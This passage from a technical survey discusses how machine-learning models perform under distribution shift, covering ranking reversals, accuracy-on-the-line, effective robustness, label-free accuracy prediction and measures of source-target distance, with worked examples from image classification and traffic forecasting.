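### The same pattern in newer systems

Ranking reversals also occur in current robot controllers. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests them on handling tasks with and without changes to the scene. The controller FastWAM completes 97.8% of the standard tasks, and π0.5 completes 93.3%. When conditions change while the robot is working, FastWAM drops to 70.1% and π0.5 to 73.8%. These scores give two points on each profile, so they show that the order changes but not where.

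In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models that answer questions about images. On a set of chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B both answered 85.1% correctly with undamaged images. On blurred, faded, rotated or centre-cropped images, InternVL averaged 84.0% and GPT-4.1 80.3%. But on images with increasingly large parts cut away from one side, InternVL averaged 42.8% and GPT-4.1 70.0%. Which model was more robust therefore depended on the kind of shift.

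The gap of 27 points is large, but the scores come from only 94 questions, and other results in *BRUCE* look odd. On a harder chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with undamaged images and 13.6% when parts of the images were missing. Rehman and Shafique got the same 0% in repeated runs and did not determine the cause. If the cause was a problem with how they prompted the models or read their answers, it could have affected other scores too.

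### Shapes of transfer profiles

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) defines an image's *failure point* as the smallest shift at which a classifier gets that image wrong. If every image stays misclassified beyond its failure point, accuracy at distance d is the share of images whose failure points lie beyond d. Accuracy then declines gradually when the failure points are spread out, and collapses when many images fail at about the same distance.

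Dünkel and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt failure. They used an image generator to produce pictures of 100 kinds of object with 14 adjustable shifts, such as heavier snow or a stronger cartoon style, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, which mostly adds clutter or hides part of an object. Under the cartoon shift, many images failed together at about 1.5 on the strength scale. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started labelling the images "comic book", one of the available labels. If so, the shift strength at which classifiers fail depends on the list of possible labels as well as on the picture.

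The same shift can also cause a gradual decline in one classifier and a sudden one in another. As pictures became more like paintings, failures rose gradually for DeiT3, a transformer, but jumped at a shift strength of 1.5 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that is more accurate on ordinary photographs. ViT, an older transformer, did best among the compared designs at a low strength but fell behind at high ones. The difference between ConvNeXt and DeiT3 is not visible in the average over all 14 shifts, where the gap between them does not grow with shift strength. One weakness of this evidence is that the pictures are artificial, and the generator may change more than the intended style or weather.

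A flat profile does not necessarily show that a model generalises well. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory-prediction models, warns that a weak predictor may lose little under a shift because its performance was already poor, and therefore also compares each model with a naive baseline. In an extreme case from the chemistry questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an older open model, answered 39.4% correctly with undamaged images and averaged the same 39.4% with blurred, faded, rotated and centre-cropped ones. Its answers probably depended very little on the images.

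Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this dependence by removing the images. The nine open models in their main comparison then lost an average of 47 points on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of expert knowledge. A model can lose little on MMMU-Pro when images are damaged simply because it can answer many of the questions from the text. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored about half a point higher with damaged images than with intact ones, but on 532 questions that gain could easily be chance.

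Some profiles do fall and then rise again. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 kinds of damage to images at low, medium and high severity. On both tests, "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels to mimic a view through textured glass, did the most harm at low severity and the least at high severity. At low severity it lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Their explanation is that these models cut an image into small square patches, which scrambling disturbs more than a change in brightness does. This would explain why glass blur is worse than a brightness change, but not why a little of it is worse than a lot. The severity levels are based on how damaged a picture looks to a person, and the order may be different for a model.

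Non-monotone profiles are the easiest to miss because testing only the two ends of the range does not reveal them. A developer who tested the digit classifier at 0 and 80 degrees would find it accurate at both angles and miss the drop in accuracy between them.

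## Whether performance at one distance predicts performance at another

The best evidence against testing at several distances comes from image classification, where accuracy on the source data often predicts accuracy on shifted data very closely. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took photographs from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure, with two graduate students on the team standing in for the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new pictures. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and the drop followed a simple rule. On CIFAR-10.1, the new version of CIFAR-10,

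new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 percentage points.

Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet, the slope was 1.11. If classifiers keep their order like this at every distance, a developer who only wants to pick the best classifier can test at a single distance.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, after applying the *probit* transform to both. This transform replaces an accuracy with the number z for which Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation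 in transformed target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Source | Target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another set of new photographs | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet photographs with the same labels | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
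| Wildlife cameras (models pre-trained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, the length of training and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, these changes moved models along the line but not off it. The line often held for a range of related shifts, and they point out that the best model on the source is then the best choice for all of those shifts.

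We can put this in terms of transfer profiles. Write z_d for a model's probit-transformed accuracy at distance d. A line at every distance means that

z_d = a_d + b_d · z_0,

with the same a_d and b_d for every model. As long as every b_d is positive, no two profiles cross, so there are no ranking reversals. A developer could even predict a new model's accuracy at distance d from its source accuracy, if someone had already measured a_d and b_d with older models.

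### Why models might fall on a line

Older theory gives little reason to expect a linear relationship between source and target accuracy. For a given distance between the two distributions, it limits how far the accuracies can differ, but any pattern is possible within that limit. Miller and colleagues therefore worked out a simple case in which the relationship must be linear.

Suppose the pictures of two classes form two clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is just θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift multiply the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres by an amount β along a random direction Δ (one cloud forwards, the other backwards). The probit accuracy becomes

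(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is the old probit accuracy times α/γ. This ratio is the same for every classifier, so only the second term could change their order. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The new probit accuracy is therefore approximately a linear function of the old one, with slope α/γ.

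For example, take two classifiers with source accuracies of 97.7% and 84.1%, and a shift that only adds spread. When the spread doubles, their accuracies fall to 84.1% and 69.1%. When it doubles again, they fall to 69.1% and 59.9%. Both accuracies approach 50% as the spread grows, but the first classifier always remains more accurate than the second.

The argument fails if the shift favours some classifiers over others. Pre-training on other data can give a classifier such an advantage, because those data may contain information about Δ. Noise can also favour some classifiers if its pattern differs from that of the pictures. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each value in the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that pixels that vary together in the pictures also tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93. Independent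 noise probably does the most harm to classifiers that rely on fine detail, which would also fit the ranking reversals on noisy digits.

### What the line does not settle

Each target has its own line. The formula for CIFAR-10.1 relates one model to another on that test set and has no term for distance, so we can't use it to predict performance on pictures that differ twice as much from the source. We have to measure a_d and b_d again at each new distance.

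A stable ranking also isn't enough to predict a model's error rate. The best ImageNet classifier that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 82.9% accuracy on the original test set to 72.2% on new photographs, which came from the same website and were chosen by nearly the same rules. It was still one of the best classifiers on the new photographs, but it was no longer accurate enough for a task that requires 80%.

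Finally, R² describes a whole pool of models, whereas a developer usually chooses between the few best. Accuracy in the ImageNet pool ranged from about 21% to 83%, and a line can fit such a wide range very closely even if models with similar accuracy swap ranks. On the new pictures, the top classifier fell to third and the fourth rose to first, though this made no practical difference because both scored 72.2%. Miller and colleagues found a much larger spread on Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images where the target images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the source scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the target.

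### Robustness beyond the line

If most models fall on a line, the interesting ones are those above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a model's height above the line its *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the target − accuracy that the line predicts from the source.

The CIFAR-10.1 formula predicts 79.4% accuracy for a classifier that scores 90% on CIFAR-10. If the classifier actually scores 83%, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.6 points. Without this subtraction, people can mistake a training method that raises accuracy everywhere for one that improves robustness.

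Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, blur, fog and adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a classifier). Others were natural, such as newly collected photographs, objects in unusual scenes and neighbouring frames of a video. Source accuracy predicted natural target accuracy well, with R² of 0.83 to 1.00 on four natural targets. But effective robustness seldom carried over from synthetic shifts to natural ones. Among models other than standard ImageNet classifiers, effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted better than the average across all corruptions, but none did so consistently.

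This is evidence about different shift directions. It doesn't tell us whether robustness to a little blur predicts robustness to a lot of blur.

Models rose above the line mainly through training on larger and more varied data, and how far they rose depended on the target. One network trained on 300 million extra images was 1.1 points above the line on the new ImageNet photographs, and 2.4 and 7.4 points above it on two video tests. Another network trained on the same images was slightly below the line. The quantity of data doesn't seem to explain the gains, because Taori and colleagues discarded up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training pictures without changing effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise attributes CLIP's position above the line to which images it was trained on.

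A model above the line isn't always the better choice. On one of the video tests, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without that training.

### Weak, missing and inverse relations

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how often target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs and compared the two accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. Only some pairs showed a linear rise. On others, models with nearly the same source accuracy differed widely in target accuracy, every model failed on the target, or the two accuracies had no visible relation.

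They never found that higher source accuracy regularly went with lower target accuracy, and they still recommend maximising source accuracy. It predicted target accuracy better than any other measure they could compute from source data. Average accuracy on *other* shifted datasets for the same task was an even better predictor.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher accuracy on the source data can go with lower accuracy at a new hospital. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that had already learned the Camelyon17 task, and measured accuracy after one to ten passes through the training data. The inverse relationship held among the versions of nearly every network. The differences in source accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they added a training method that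 makes copies of a classifier rely on different features. Accuracy at the new hospital then rose with source accuracy up to a point and fell after it.

The falling line disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot. The plot then showed one of Wenzel's patterns, with similar source accuracy and widely varying target accuracy. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because those studies compared too narrow a selection of models. They also found inverse relations to some extent on four of five further datasets, this time with well-known training methods.

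They also suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Small shifts leave most clues intact, so models that do better on the source also tend to do better on the target. Larger shifts make more of the clues misleading, which weakens or reverses the relation, and after an extreme shift hardly anything learned on the source is useful. The gene predictors follow this pattern. At t = 0.5, least squares, anchor regression and the causal predictor rank in the same order as on the source. At t = 2 there is no clear relation between source error and target error, and at t = 4 the order is reversed.

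The training procedure can also make the relationship between source and target accuracy negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label. When some training labels were wrong and networks were trained until they fitted every wrong label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relationship was positive without the wrong labels, or when training stopped early.

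Accuracy on one dataset can also rise overall with accuracy on another, yet fall on some of its examples. CINIC-10 has one of the closest linear fits in the table above, but *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) identified a set of correctly labelled CINIC-10 photographs on which accuracy falls by about 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%. These photographs were chosen for that property, so they don't show how common it is. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets and found groups of pictures with a common theme on which the linear relation doesn't hold.

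Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that benchmarks with a tight rising line lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can use the background as a clue, which lowers its accuracy only if the target data include animals on the other background. I think the argument is right about what a tight line can prove, but it doesn't establish how often a system in use will face such shifts.

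### Choosing a training method for a distant target

All these models stopped learning before the test on the target. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) compared methods that first adapt to a few labelled examples from the target. *Meta-learning* trains a model on many small classification tasks from the source so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Simple fine-tuning trains an ordinary classifier on the source and then trains it further on the target examples. Meta-learning had done better in earlier studies, where the new classes came from the same kind of photographs as the old ones.

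Guo and colleagues trained models on everyday photographs and tested them on four targets increasingly unlike those photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent with five classes and five examples of each, so guessing gives 20%. The meta-learning column is for prototypical networks, which had the highest average accuracy of the meta-learning methods.

| Target, from near to far | Meta-learning | Fine-tuning all layers | Lead of fine-tuning |
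|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 79.7 | 89.3 | 9.5 |
| Satellite images | 73.3 | 79.1 | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | 39.6 | 48.1 | 8.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 24.1 | 26.0 | 1.9 |

Fine-tuning is ahead on all four targets, and its lead doesn't grow with distance. The ranking reverses somewhere between the similar photographs used in earlier tests and the nearest of these targets. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) found that the ranking also reversed over a smaller shift, with a simple baseline beating every meta-learning method when the target was photographs of bird species.

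This result supports both sides. A developer who tested only on familiar photographs would have chosen the wrong method for all four targets, but a single test on crop diseases would have given the right choice for the other three. On the X-rays both methods perform close to chance, so a test there would have shown little difference between them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels for a distant target can be expensive, and for future data they don't exist yet. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy without them. The developer runs pairs of models on unlabelled target data and counts how often they give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a tight line, with R² of at least 0.95, agreement follows a line with almost the same slope and intercept, so the developer can use it in place of the missing accuracy line. Where R² for accuracy is below about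 0.75, the linear fit for agreement is similarly weak, which is a sign that the estimate shouldn't be trusted.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free predictors of performance on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 when a predictor puts all the models in the right order and negative when it tends to reverse them. One predictor, *neighbourhood invariance*, alters each test picture slightly and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

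| Target | What changes | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | Data collection | 0.996 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.991 | 0.818 |
| ObjectNet | Camera position | 0.973 | 0.875 |
| Wildlife cameras | Camera location | 0.508 | 0.540 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | −0.530 | −0.786 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 | −0.513 |

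On two sets of corrupted ImageNet images with five levels of severity, neighbourhood invariance became a worse predictor as the corruption grew, so accuracy would become harder to predict as it fell. But distance can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues point out that several predictors work well on ObjectNet, which is also a strong shift. They suspect that misleading clues matter more. In a set of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and models then classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a predictor based on confidence will miss these errors.

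Language models also lose different amounts of accuracy under different changes to the same task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy on a price-tag task fell from 96% to 91% with a new currency format and to 80% with typing errors. The paper predicts whether an answer is correct from features inside the model that help cause the answer. These predictions were more reliable under shift than predictions from other features.

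### When one distance is enough

A single test can be enough to choose between models when their error rates aren't needed. The candidates should have learned from the same data by similar methods. Earlier tests of comparable models must also have covered the same direction of shift, at least as far out as the system will go in use, and found throughout that scores at one distance, plotted against scores at another, fall close to a rising line. The candidates' scores should differ by more than the usual scatter around that line.

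Suppose the engineer with the street camera has tested twenty classifiers at every stop from noon to night, and their accuracy ranking stayed the same. She can then choose between two new classifiers of the same kind by their noon scores, if the gap is clear, and use the lines she has already measured to estimate the winner's accuracy at night. She can't do the same for a model trained on pictures from the whole web, because its noon and night accuracies may fall on a different line. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also warns that such large training sets may already contain pictures like those in the test. If so, her night photographs aren't far from the model's training data.

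Even when performance at one distance predicts performance at another, an evaluator still has to test once over a range of distances for each family of models. She can then reuse the result until the models or the shift change.

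## How to measure the distance between source and target

A system's transfer profile plots its performance on each target against that target's distance from the source. Changing how distance is measured moves the points sideways but never up or down, so it can't change which of two systems does better on a given target. It can still make a gradual decline look sudden, move the breaking point or put the targets in a different order.

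Evaluators mostly measure the distance between source and target by the setting of a controlled change, the number of attributes the two share, similarity to the closest training example, or a statistical distance between their whole distributions.

### Settings, counts and closest examples

The simplest measure is the value of a setting that the evaluator controls, such as noise level, rotation angle or text length. It is exact and easy to repeat, but it exists only for changes that someone can make on purpose, which excludes differences like those between two hospitals' X-rays.

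We also have to compare the setting with its value in the source. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports on traffic-light control programs trained in a scenario with about 4,000 vehicles. They got the largest share of vehicles through at about that number and did worse with either more or fewer. The distance here is therefore the difference between the number of vehicles and 4,000.

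Equal increases in the size of a shift need not be equally hard to handle, and for some shifts size may hardly matter. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* proves that if a shift can change every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the correct label is guaranteed to be recoverable only when the classes are distinct enough and the target is close to the source. If the shift changes only a limited part of the image, the label is recoverable however large the change is. For example, a cow is still recognisable with the moon behind it. These theorems concern whether the image still contains enough information to identify the label, so a classifier that relies on the background can still fail.

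When several things change at once, an evaluator can count the attributes that source and target share. The engineer with the street camera might list city, camera, weather, season and hour, then count how many are the same in the test set as in her training photographs. This needs no mathematics and also works for text, where researchers can define levels by what each test shares with the training data. But every attribute counts the same, so replacing the camera with another of the same model is as big a step as going from noon to midnight. The count also depends on how she divides the attributes. If she splits weather into rain, fog and wind, a storm that brings rain and wind moves the target two steps instead of one.

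For the third kind of measure, she would find the most similar training photograph for each test photograph. This exposes near-copies that make a test easier than it looks. Chemists use the same idea when they report cross-split overlap, such as the share of test molecules with a similar molecule in the training set. The measure requires a definition of "similar", and one close neighbour is weak evidence about the rest of the data. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, tried using the distance between the two closest series to compare whole datasets. It was near zero for most pairs, so it barely distinguished them.

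### Wasserstein-1 and its relatives

Statistical distances compare all the source data with all the target data. Suppose a road sensor counts 20, 30, 40 and 50 cars in four periods of a weekday, and 30, 40, 50 and 60 in the same periods on a Saturday. The *Wasserstein-1* distance is the smallest average amount by which we have to move the weekday counts to turn them into the Saturday counts. Raising each count by 10 achieves this minimum, so the distance is 10 cars.

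In general, we pair up the probability in P with the probability in Q, take the average of |x − y| over the pairs, and choose the pairing that makes this average smallest. For single numbers the best pairing matches lowest with lowest and highest with highest, which gives

W₁(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du,

where F_P⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of the readings in P does not exceed.

The table compares it with two other measures on invented Saturdays. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap, at any value, between the two distributions' shares of readings at or below that value.

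| Saturday readings (weekday: 20, 30, 40, 50) | Wasserstein-1 | KS | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 10, 30, 40, 60 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 120, 130, 140, 150 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 220, 230, 240, 250 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 50, 40, 30, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in means misses a change in spread, and KS stops growing once the two sets of readings no longer overlap. All three measures are zero in the last row because they ignore the order of the readings. If the rush hour moved from morning to evening, none of them would detect it, but a forecaster trained on the weekday pattern would be badly wrong.

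These distances also ignore labels. If the city started counting electric scooters as bicycles, the distance between the old and new pictures would be zero, but some of the classifier's answers would become wrong. Even when the labelling rule stays the same, an easy transfer problem can have a larger Wasserstein distance than a hard one, as an example in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) shows.

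### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, defined a distance that counts only differences that could matter to the classifiers under consideration. Let H be the set of two-label classifiers that a training method can produce. Take any two of them, h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The divergence is twice the largest such gap:

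d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

It lies between 0 and 2. For any classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

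An evaluator can estimate a divergence of this kind without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. In a simpler version, which uses single classifiers instead of pairs, the estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of the best classifier's two error rates). If that classifier mistakes 10% of source inputs for target inputs and 10% of target inputs for source inputs, the estimate is 1.6. But λ depends on the target labels, so the evaluator has to assume it is small. With finite samples, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.

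The bound gives only an upper limit on target error, so classifiers with very different profiles can satisfy it. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the target. The correct label is "high" above 0.5, and each classifier in H is a cut-off. Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 are both wrong on 10% of the source. Two cut-offs disagree on the inputs between them, and the difference between their source and target disagreement is largest for 0.5 and 0.7, which disagree on 20% of the source and all of the target. So ½ d is 0.8, λ is zero because a cut-off of 0.5 is always right, and the bound allows both classifiers an error of up to 90%. Their actual errors on this target are 0% for the cut-off of 0.4 and 50% for the cut-off of 0.6.

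If the target moves further up, to between 0.6 and 0.8, the divergence and the bound stay the same, but the cut-off of 0.6 now has zero error too, down from 50%.

For neural networks, upper bounds on target error are usually too high to be useful. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. Much of the looseness came from the terms for finite samples. They tightened the bounds considerably by combining them with a newer, data-dependent analysis.

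### Nine shifts in road traffic

Experiments might still link distance to error, even if theory doesn't. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested this on Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series, without training them further. Each model received the last 512 readings from a road sensor and predicted the next 12.

The readings came from three standard datasets with 1,248 sensors in total. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts. The comparisons in each dataset were between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak hours, and between most of the sensors and a group in a different area. Distance was the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of raw readings, and harm was the percentage change in the mean absolute error of the forecasts.

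| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Error, Chronos-2 | Error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (mph) | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | New area | 5.5 | **+18.7%** | **+20.6%** |
| PEMS-BAY (mph) | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | New area | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Weekend | 55.1 | **+28.6%** | **+8.4%** |
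| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | New area | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Off-peak hours are the most distant target in every dataset, and both models forecast them better than peak hours. In LargeST-SD, the weekend is the nearest target and the only one where the models got worse. After scaling distances within each dataset and averaging the two models, Bishi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.47 between distance and harm (p = 0.20). Measuring distance by KS or the difference in means gave −0.25 and −0.41. With nine settings, the apparent link between larger distances and less harm could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the positive relation that people assume when they use distance as a warning.

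Part of the negative correlation comes from how they measured harm. Absolute errors tend to be smaller when there is less traffic, which makes quiet hours look easy. When they used relative error instead, the correlation over all 18 combinations of model and setting was only −0.12, and Chronos-2 did 63% worse off-peak in LargeST-SD. When they measured how much each model's advantage over a simple historical average shrank, the correlation was 0.02, though the LargeST-SD weekend was still the worst of the nine settings. The result for new areas in LargeST-SD is less certain, because it changed sign when they grouped the sensors differently.

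The shift from weekdays to weekends also changed which model was best, even though it had the smallest measured distance. Bishi and colleagues ranked six forecasters on LargeST-SD and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Between weekdays and weekends, τ was 0.333, so five of the 15 pairs of forecasters changed order. Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth, and the historical average overtook both large models. For every other shift in the three datasets, τ was at least 0.867.

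Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. One possible reason is that the model's input on a Saturday is almost all weekday readings, while by Sunday it includes Saturday's. The input is 512 readings at 15-minute intervals, which cover a little over five days.

Training on weekends prevented the failure. Bishi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Graph WaveNet, on this dataset. Its average weekend error was 15.4 vehicles when its training sample included weekends and 29.3 when a sample of the same size did not, although the distance between weekday and weekend readings was the same in both cases.

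### Why a large distance can be harmless

Chronos-2 rescales every input before it makes a forecast. It subtracts the mean m(x) of the readings x and divides by their standard deviation s(x), forecasts in these rescaled units with a network g, and then reverses the rescaling:

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x). The rescaled input is therefore

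(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

the same as before. The network g gives the same output, and reversing the rescaling gives

f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g(…) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

Shifting or scaling every reading shifts or scales the forecast by the same amount. Suppose the model is given counts of 20, 30, 40 and 50 cars and predicts 58, and the true number is 60. If every count had been 100 higher, the model would have predicted 158 and the true number would have been 160. The error is 2 in both cases, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of counts is 100, and it would be 1,000 if every count had been 1,000 higher. Halving every count halves the absolute error and leaves the relative error unchanged.

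Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling a real input doubled Chronos-2's forecasts exactly. Adding 1,000 to the input changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM uses a similar rescaling, and its deviations were below one part in a million.

The proof shows how a large distance can be harmless, but it doesn't explain why a small distance did so much harm. It covers cases where past and future readings move together. On a Saturday morning, most of the past readings come from weekdays and the future ones don't, so rescaling can't remove the change. Measuring distance on the rescaled inputs didn't help either, as its correlation with harm was −0.56 over the 18 combinations. That measure still ignores the order of the readings.

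Even a measure that captured every difference could not show whether a shift helps or harms predictions, because a distance has no sign. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes this point about models for tabular data and gives examples from income and hospital-readmission records where the distribution shifts without hurting predictions.

### Where distance does predict error

Distance has predicted forecasting loss better when the source and target are separate datasets. Chen and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each of 30 time-series datasets and computed the Wasserstein distance between them. They then trained forecasting models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. For models trained on a traffic or electricity dataset, the correlation between distance and forecasting loss was above 0.60. Bishi and colleagues accept this result. They suggest that differences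 in level and scale between datasets contribute strongly to the distance, whereas their own shifts were within one dataset.

But Chen and colleagues chose those two sources as illustrations, and for a source of Uber trip counts the correlation was negative. *DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, is less favourable. It compared ten measures on 46 datasets, with and without further training on the target. The table shows the average correlation with forecasting error on 14 datasets set aside for testing.

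| Model and procedure | Wasserstein | Best single measure | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE, no further training | 0.445 | 0.580 (matching that allows stretching in time) | 0.601 |
| Lag-Llama, no further training | 0.361 | 0.618 (distance between average series) | 0.697 |
| Time-MoE, trained further on target | 0.516 | 0.537 (distance between principal components) | 0.617 |
| Lag-Llama, trained further on target | 0.011 | 0.435 (maximum mean discrepancy) | 0.479 |

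The Wasserstein distance averaged 0.333, and a different measure was best in each row. Liu and colleagues did better with a weighted combination of measures, fitted on transfer results from other datasets. For tabular data, *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.933 between a learned distance and the loss of accuracy, though over only nine tasks.

Some of these correlations may reflect how hard the targets are. An erratic series is difficult for every model and may also be far from most other datasets, which produces a correlation even if the choice of source makes no difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they measure include this difficulty. This is a problem for choosing a source for a particular target, but not for predicting which targets will have high error.

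### Transfer in two directions

Wasserstein-1 and the divergence in the bound are symmetric, so the distance from source to target is the same as the distance from target to source, but transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three language models on puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. They trained one version of each model on small grids (up to 15 × 15) and another on large grids (above 16 × 16), using rules from the same 123 families. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

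| Model | Small to small | Large to small | Large to large | Small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 51.4 | 65.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 12.7 |
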